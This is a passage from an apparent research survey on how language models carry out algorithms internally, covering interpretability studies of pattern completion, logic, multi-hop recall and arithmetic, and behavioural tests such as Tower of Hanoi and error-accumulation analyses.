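| Symbol abstraction heads (early layers) | third word of each example | the earlier copy of that word | the variable, A or B, that the word stands for |
| Symbolic induction heads (middle layers) | end of the prompt | third word of each example | the variable that should come next |
| Retrieval heads (later layers) | end of the prompt | "fish" | a higher score for "fish" |

The first step turns a word into a variable by passing on the position of its earlier copy, not the word itself. At the second "dog", a symbol abstraction head finds the first "dog" and in effect records "same as the first word". It would record the same thing at the second "green". The later heads can therefore continue the pattern without using the particular words in the examples.

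To test this, the researchers used a second prompt with the words in another order:

lamp dog dog

chair green green

seven fish …

The second prompt has the pattern ABB, so its answer is again "fish". The third word of each example is also the same as before, but it now stands for B instead of A. If the early heads pass on the variable, copying their outputs at these third words from the second prompt into the first should make the model treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "seven". Copying the second prompt's answer couldn't produce "seven", because the right answer to both prompts is "fish".

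The patches shifted the model's preference from "fish" towards "seven" at the expected places, first in early layers at the third word of each example, and then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Using a different pair of prompts, which had the same examples but reversed the last two words, the researchers located the retrieval heads in later layers. Attention patterns fitted the roles in the table. When the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control, they had to ablate almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

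The symbolic induction heads are largely separate from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with how much a head contributes to "function vectors", which earlier researchers had found to represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. So the symbolic induction heads may be a mechanism that researchers had already described in other terms.

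The three operations come close to a whole algorithm, because they lead all the way from the prompt to the answer and the researchers tested each of them. But the algorithm only chooses between two patterns of three words. The patching results come from 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and they measure shifts in the scores of the two words, not how often the answer changed. The variables also aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the procedure, and suggest that this might explain why the subject matter of a problem can affect how well a model reasons about it.

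### A different way to finish the pattern

Small transformers can learn the same task without all three types of head. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on ABA and ABB problems, each with one complete example. They found three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The model seemed to store the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of the residual stream, then rotate them or not, depending on the pattern, so that the correct word was where the output layer would read it.

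Li and Webb also measured when a model stores the pattern in a form that doesn't depend on the words. They averaged the activations at the third word separately over many ABA examples and many ABB examples. In a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations, added the ABB average, and checked whether the model gave the ABB answer. Their "flip rate" is the share of problems on which this works.

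Models trained on two patterns with a vocabulary of 100 words reached 95% accuracy on new problems, but their flip rate was only 5%, so they had evidently found another way to get the answers. The flip rate was 95% for models trained on ten patterns with the same vocabulary, and close to 100% for models trained on two patterns with a vocabulary of 500 words or more. Even with two patterns and the small vocabulary, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the model had learned the task, much like the delayed change from memorized sums to rotation in modular addition.

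In another experiment, half of the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The models could then solve the task by learning which role each word had, and their flip rate fell to almost zero. When these roles were reversed at test time, models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but models with larger vocabularies still gave the right answers. A low flip rate therefore doesn't always mean a model can't generalise.

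A network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. This shows that attention isn't necessary for the first operation, and that a high flip rate establishes little about the rest of the procedure. Li and Webb don't know how the network without attention carries it out. Taylor Webb is a co-author of both studies of these patterns and of the AlgEval paper, so other groups have yet to confirm much of this work.

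### True, false and the steps between them

Patterns of repeated words involve only sameness and difference, whereas propositional logic also has "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and rules for combining them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only earlier study of how language models carry out propositional reasoning internally covered simple implications. In that study, which examined Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, Hong and colleagues (2024) found four types of attention head, which respectively locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and select an answer.

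Chen and colleagues tested 11 kinds of logical rule on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false and C = (not A or not B), and the model has to give the value of C. C is true because B is false. In the matched prompt, B is true, so C is false. About half of the problems need two steps, because the model first has to work out an intermediate value. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

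The researchers divided each prompt into facts, the logical expression and the question, and ablated one block at a time in each layer. In all four models, ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, ablating the expression in middle layers, and ablating the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't merely follow the order of the text.

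The researchers then used activation patching to find which tokens carried the information. They copied activations from a prompt into its matched partner and measured how far the partner's answer moved back towards the original one. In early layers, the effect was concentrated at the words "true" and "false" in the facts. In later layers, it moved to the last token of the expression and then to the last token of the question. Patching tokens inside a block, such as "or", had almost no effect. Patching the truth values still had some effect in late layers, and this effect tended to be larger for harder problems (average correlation 0.45). Chen and colleagues think that models return to the original facts when they can't compress everything they need into one forward pass.

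They also sorted attention heads into three types. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend from the question or expression back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ablating 64 heads outside these types raised it by 0.04.

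The evidence for these types is much weaker in the other two model families. Removing any of the three types lowered Llama's accuracy by about the same amount, and Mistral also did badly after the researchers removed heads that had no assigned role. Both models were poor at the task even before any heads were removed. When the facts came first, Llama answered both prompts in a pair correctly only 38% of the time and Mistral 35%, compared with about 75% for the Qwen3 models and 25% for random guessing. The researchers analyzed only pairs with two correct answers, so some of the pairs they analyzed for Llama and Mistral were probably lucky guesses.

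This study therefore found an order of processing and some routes for information, but did not find an algorithm for logic. A model might work out "not A" and "not B" and then combine them with "or", or it might have learned that expressions of this form are true unless both letters are true. With either method, it would need to process the facts before the expression and the expression before the answer. The methods would differ in what the MLPs calculate, and Chen and colleagues say they know when those layers matter but not what they calculate. The two-step problems could help distinguish the two methods. If the model works out the intermediate value, swapping only that value should change the answer to exactly what the second rule gives for the new value.

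### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Researchers have carried out a swap of this kind on factual questions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". A model could get there in two steps, or hops, by first identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas. But it could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two names often occur together.

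The researchers found separate features for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin", and they tested how these were linked by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying the name of a capital but left the Texas features largely unaffected. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the type of answer separately and then combine them.

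They then took the features for California from a question about Oakland. When they suppressed Texas in the Dallas question and activated California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the answer must have depended on the model's internal representation of the state. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some required a stronger intervention.

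The analysis also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so this is another case in which a model reaches the same answer by several routes. The California swap shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but not how much that route normally contributes.

### When the second hop comes too late

A model that knows two facts may still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To reach the answer, Yoko Ono, the model first has to identify John Lennon. They built 82,020 such questions and, for each model, removed those it could still answer when "Imagine" or "performer" was left out, since answering them would not require both facts.

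They copied each vector into a separate prompt that led the model to name and describe what the vector represented. At the word corresponding to "Imagine", this method recovered the middle entity, the equivalent of "John Lennon", in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, for questions it got right, the middle entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

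Biran and colleagues argue that the model can find John Lennon too late to use him. The facts about spouses may be available only in certain layers, and a forward pass can't return to layers it has already gone through. If this is the main cause of failure, the middle entity should appear later when the model gets the question wrong:

| Model | Number of layers | Mean layer, right answers | Mean layer, wrong answers |
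|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

It did in four of the six models, but in Llama 2 7B the difference was tiny. These averages also leave out cases where the method never found the middle entity, so they support the explanation only modestly.

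A more direct test is back-patching. The researchers took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, and let the model continue from there. This lets the information about John Lennon pass through earlier layers that might supply his spouse. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one patch produced the right answer. This is good evidence that the models often had the information they needed, but in too late a layer. However, 66% is an upper limit on how often lateness causes failure, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a question as fixed if any of them worked.

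### Does the second hop work for any fact?

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested how well models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, combine facts after fine-tuning on invented ones. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning. So they had not learned a rule that applies to every pair of facts. One possible reason is that fine-tuning stores both new facts in similar layers, where the model can't use the first to retrieve the second, but the failure alone doesn't show this.

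Real facts create the opposite problem, because a model may have seen the first and last items of a chain together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer correctly just by associating her with the United States. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data. Pan and colleagues report that removing such shortcuts can cut performance to nearly a third.

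Newer models are better at combining facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are not a current limit. They also don't show whether the better models have a more general way to combine facts or just find the first fact sooner.

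Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that disabling one set of components lowered a model's factual recall by 15% and hardly affected its reasoning, while disabling another set did the reverse. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so 15% is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B. Even a firmer result would show only which components recall and reasoning each depend on, not what procedure the model uses for either.

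Research on two-hop questions has identified one operation, using the result of one lookup as the input to another, and the order in which the lookups happen. It hasn't found a procedure that a model could repeat for a chain of any length.

### A shared format for intermediate results

If "Texas" is an intermediate result, later layers need to be able to read it whether the question asks for the state's capital or its governor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports evidence of a shared format for such results. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many parts of the brain can read it. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people can describe a plan they are making but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.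 The researchers compare models and brains only by function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

They looked for representations of words that a model is ready to write, even if it never writes them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change in the residual stream at some layer ℓ. They calculated how such a change affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, which turns an activation h into a score for every token:

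scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that an activation like h tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from the effect of one particular prompt.

For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Such words typically appeared after about the first third of the layers, and the model's next word replaced them in the last few layers.

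When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. This suggests that the model uses the shared format for some intermediate steps but doesn't need it for much of its other processing. In the Dallas example, "Texas" is plausibly one of these steps, because the model uses it to reach the answer without writing it.

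These findings concern how models store and share intermediate results but don't identify an algorithm that produces or combines them. If the lens doesn't show an intermediate result, that isn't good evidence that the model skipped the step, because most of the model's features lie outside the shared format and the researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Same as the first word" doesn't correspond to one, so the lens could miss the kind of variable that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B.

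## Behavioural tests of whether models follow an algorithm

Researchers can also use a model's replies alone to test whether it follows an algorithm. They change a problem in ways that should make little difference if it does.

| Test | Example | What a general procedure predicts | Why a model might fail anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer input | 12-digit numbers instead of 3-digit ones | each step is as accurate as before | more steps give more chances to slip |
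| Renamed symbols | random labels for the pieces of a puzzle | no change | the model may have trouble writing unfamiliar names |
| Changed numbers | 7 boxes of 8 eggs instead of 4 boxes of 6 | the same method gives the new answer | the new sum may be harder |
| Supplied algorithm | a rule for every move, stated in the prompt | success, if finding the rule was the only difficulty | the model may slip while applying the rule |
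| Scored steps | a check of every move, not just the result | errors occur at identifiable steps | the written steps may not have produced the answer |

### Three-digit multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used several of these tests on the models of the time. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew.

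To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers represented the school method as a computation graph. Each node is a value, and arrows connect it to the values needed to calculate it. The graph for 7 × 49 contains these steps:

7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6

7 × 4 = 28

28 + 6 = 34, so the answer is 343

The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, or roughly how many values the method has to handle at once. Accuracy was lower on problems with more parallelism.

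Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step didn't fix this. They also continued training for 60 epochs, at a cost of $50,000, hoping for the delayed improvement that small networks show on modular addition, but the model still failed on larger problems.

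They proposed that the models string together pieces of calculation they have already seen instead of applying general rules. In the example, the whole calculation that leads to 34 also occurs in 7 × 349, so a model that was trained on 7 × 349 could reuse it. The researchers found that the calculations behind the nodes had occurred more often in the training data for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong.

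That correlation fits the matching hypothesis, but it also fits a model that runs the school method and is more reliable on the steps it saw most often in training. The failure on larger numbers is better evidence against a general procedure, at least in GPT-3.

The researchers also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right by a shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends largely on their first digits. The models learned these patterns. For 7 × 49, knowing the rough size and last digit narrows the answer to 343 or a nearby number such as 353. Longer products have many middle digits that the rough size and last digit don't determine, and these were the digits that Bai and colleagues' small transformer never learned.

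### Scoring every step

Researchers can use a computation graph to classify each mistake in a model's written working. Suppose a model writes 7 × 9 = 62. This is a local error, because the inputs were right and the calculation was wrong. If the model then writes down 2 as the last digit, it makes a propagation error, because it correctly processes a wrong value. If it nevertheless gives the correct answer, 343, Dziri and colleagues call this a restoration error, because the answer doesn't follow from the steps before it.

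Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers concluded that the models could perform single steps but couldn't combine them into a correct whole. However, one early error makes every later value that depends on it wrong, even if the model performs the remaining steps correctly. We would therefore also expect a high share of propagation errors from a model that follows the method but occasionally makes a mistake.

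Restoration errors, where a correct final answer follows at least one error in the working, are harder to reconcile with the school method. They accounted for 82.3% of the correct answers on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training. The written steps can't fully explain those answers. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized many products during pretraining. A model might also have calculated parts of the answer internally, without using what it had written.

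### Multiplying with and without written reasoning

Later models can multiply much larger numbers, but their scores depend heavily on how much they write first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct:

| Model | Addition, maximal reasoning | Addition, minimal or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, minimal or no reasoning |
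|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 76.6% | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4% | 74.6% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 82.2% | 42.2% | 20.6% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 multiplied less accurately than the other three models, but with maximal reasoning it was far more accurate than they were. A score for GPT-5's multiplication therefore means little unless we know how much it was allowed to write. The difference between the two settings is consistent with the theoretical results on chain of thought. All four models are more than a year old, so their scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

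Access to tools also changes what a test measures. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition, so its score shows that it chose a suitable program.

Without code, mistakes in carrying and in lining up digits accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. People doing column addition make the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the models keep track of columns in some form. The errors don't show that the models work from right to left, because a model could work out all the digits in parallel and still misjudge a carry.

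### Four puzzles and a collapse

Arithmetic tests cover only a few procedures, and many models have had extra training on arithmetic. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two disks take three moves, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

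In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On each puzzle, accuracy fell as the size increased and was almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

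"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. If the main difficulty were finding a method, supplying one should have helped, unless the models already knew it. They may have known how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise. The result therefore suggests that the models struggled to carry out the method reliably, but it doesn't show whether they had learned it.

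Where the models failed depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with 10. A model that applied one fixed procedure with the same reliability at every size should not, on average, fail earlier on the larger puzzle.

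### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse was mostly a product of the experimental design. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study included such puzzles and counted models as failing them. This criticism is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their conclusion stands because the models already failed at three pairs.

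Lawsen's other main objection is that long solutions don't fit in the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks but not 13. But he acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below this limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes a model that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

That may explain some missing moves, but not wrong ones. Shojaee and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. When they had DeepSeek-R1 pick each token without randomness, its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

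Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from where the model had stopped, so that no single reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits do not fully explain the failures.

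The results were different for River Crossing, where Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. With a boat that size, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same step. Everyone stays with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is shorter but finding it requires a search, because few sequences of crossings are allowed.

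### Small errors over many steps

Eight disks seem like a suspiciously small number at which to fail. But each extra disk doubles the work, so even a low error rate can make success disappear within a few sizes. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

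| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that had learned the rule and applied it correctly 99% of the time would therefore usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten. Dziri and colleagues had proved a more general version of this result. If at each step a model makes a mistake with probability ε and returns to the right value by luck with probability at most c, its chance of being right after many steps can't stay above c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, that is about 9%. They saw this as a possible inherent limit of transformers, but the argument applies to anything, including a person, that makes independent errors and can't check its work.

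Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same calculation around. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps correctly, and at 99.9% this rises to 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the score on a test of single steps, lets the model complete about ten times as many steps.

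### When errors feed on earlier errors

To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and all the facts they needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to many five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "stone" is 40 and "river" is −15, receiving "stone" and then "river" takes the total from 0 to 40 to 25. Every turn uses the same two operations, lookup and addition, however many turns there are.

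All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so accuracy per turn was falling as the conversation went on.

The length of the conversation and the mistakes in it are both possible causes. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length had little effect on them, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

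Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it follows from training models to predict the likely continuation of a text, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. In such a model, one error raises the chance of the next, so the model's accuracy on each step of a procedure can be almost perfect at first and still fall quickly.

The Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers. Another possible reason is that the software deletes their reasoning from previous turns. Removing the earlier history helped models that don't reason in writing. Telling models to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem.

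The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was no more than six for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without a chain of thought. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 kept a running total.

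### The same step, wrong every time

If errors were independent, we could remove most of them by asking several times and taking the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It split the puzzle into single moves and chose each move by a vote among separate model calls. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of this, it needed an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move.

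The method doesn't transfer to every puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave newer models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but in larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely, because if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among many copies will almost always choose it.

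Different models mostly found different moves difficult, which suggests that the moves aren't difficult in themselves. This counts against the idea that a model applies one rule to every position, since that rule would be equally hard to follow at each one. The models seem more likely to use a procedure with gaps, or a set of heuristics that covers most positions but not all.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model look ahead. When the votes disagreed, the model wrote eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the results were combined. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323. Looking ahead may help because a wrong move soon leads to an impossible position, which the model can notice and correct. The accuracy of the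 models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed at far smaller sizes, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because here an outside program carried out part of the algorithm by storing the position, calling the model and counting the votes.

### What a sudden collapse looks like

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) give a third account of errors on long tasks in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They attribute the errors to noise in attention rather than to earlier mistakes or particular steps. Each step of such a task depends on only a few tokens among many similar ones. In adding two 50-digit numbers, for example, a model needs one digit from each number and a carry at each step. In their account, if the model's attention is slightly off, it also picks up a little information from every irrelevant token. This noise grows with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong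 token once the noise passes a threshold.

Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can point. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve, for a noise rate of 0.0001, with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
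|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops steeply. The model uses the same method at every length, but someone who saw only the results could easily conclude that the method had stopped working at around length 100.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using 200,000 prompts. The formula usually fitted the results well, while the assumption of independent errors fitted them badly. One task was a Tower of Hanoi that combined two of the tests described earlier. The researchers labelled the disks at random, so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution, and told the models to choose each disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last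 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve the formula predicted.

The formula's good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism. The researchers didn't examine the models' attention, and a version of the formula in which noise grows more slowly fitted about as well. If irrelevant digits cause the errors, labelling every digit with its place should help. To test this, they asked Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, such as 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 for 7869, and multiply the polynomials. Flash became more accurate than the stronger Pro model was with an ordinary prompt. This fits the proposed mechanism, although the new prompt also gave Flash a different method to follow.

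### Same score, different procedure

Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally the most accurate of the three models, but the only one for which the formula failed completely. Its accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that it was using different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and process them in a fixed way. With this prompt, its errors followed the predicted curve. The explanation is still inferred from outputs, but it shows how the most accurate model could have the least consistent procedure.

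Success on difficult mathematics also leaves it uncertain whether a model follows an algorithm. Such problems can often be solved in several ways, and a grader checks the answer or the proof, not the computation that produced it. A model might search systematically, recognize a similar problem, or try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. A model can also be strong at difficult mathematics but weak at long puzzles, because they make different demands. A proof may depend on one unusual idea followed by a few pages of argument, while the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks requires more than a thousand routine moves without an error.

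Stating a procedure is different from carrying it out. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. A model that writes the program correctly has the method in some form, but it may have memorized the code, which is common in textbooks. It also doesn't have to carry out the steps itself, because a computer runs the code. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 but then described a method it hadn't used.

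A model that fails a task may still have an algorithm for it. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. On move 23, when it should have moved the smallest disk, it made an invalid move by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making invalid moves and wrote after move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127. The model may have followed the rule but lost track of where the disks were, or it may have reproduced the start of a memorized solution, and either would produce the same first 22 moves.

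Starting the model from an unfamiliar position in the middle of the puzzle could help distinguish them, because a rule that depends only on the position would still work there, while a memorized beginning would not. Researchers can also change an intermediate value in the text, much as they swap values inside a model. In the running-total task, suppose they replace the total of 40 with 50 before the model receives "river", which is worth −15. A model that updates the last total should answer 35, while one that adds up all the words again should answer 25. Both methods give the same correct answer on an unaltered conversation, so measuring accuracy there can't distinguish them.

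## Whether findings from small models hold in large ones

The most complete accounts of algorithms inside transformers come from small models trained on a single task. Four things might carry over from such a model to a large one: the exact components, such as an attention head in a particular layer; the representation, such as numbers placed on circles; the procedure, such as adding by rotation; or just the research method, such as swapping an intermediate value and predicting the new answer.

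Part of a finding from small models can hold in a large model without the rest. For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, as work on small modular-addition networks would suggest, but it answers questions about them by ordinary addition.

### How large the studied models are

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the same mechanisms in six pretrained models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Most other detailed studies concentrate on one model or a few:

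| Study | Main model | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | about 0.2 million | modular addition |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | six-layer transformer | 1.2 million | paths in trees |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2 small design | 86 million | made-up grammars |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 124 million | indirect objects |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 6 billion | addition |
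| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 8 billion | short arithmetic |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | sums, months, weekdays and hours |
| Schiffman | GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 | 124 million to 32 billion | verb agreement, indirect objects |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama3-70B | 70 billion | patterns of three words |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | counting down to a length |
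| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not published | short sums, two-hop facts |

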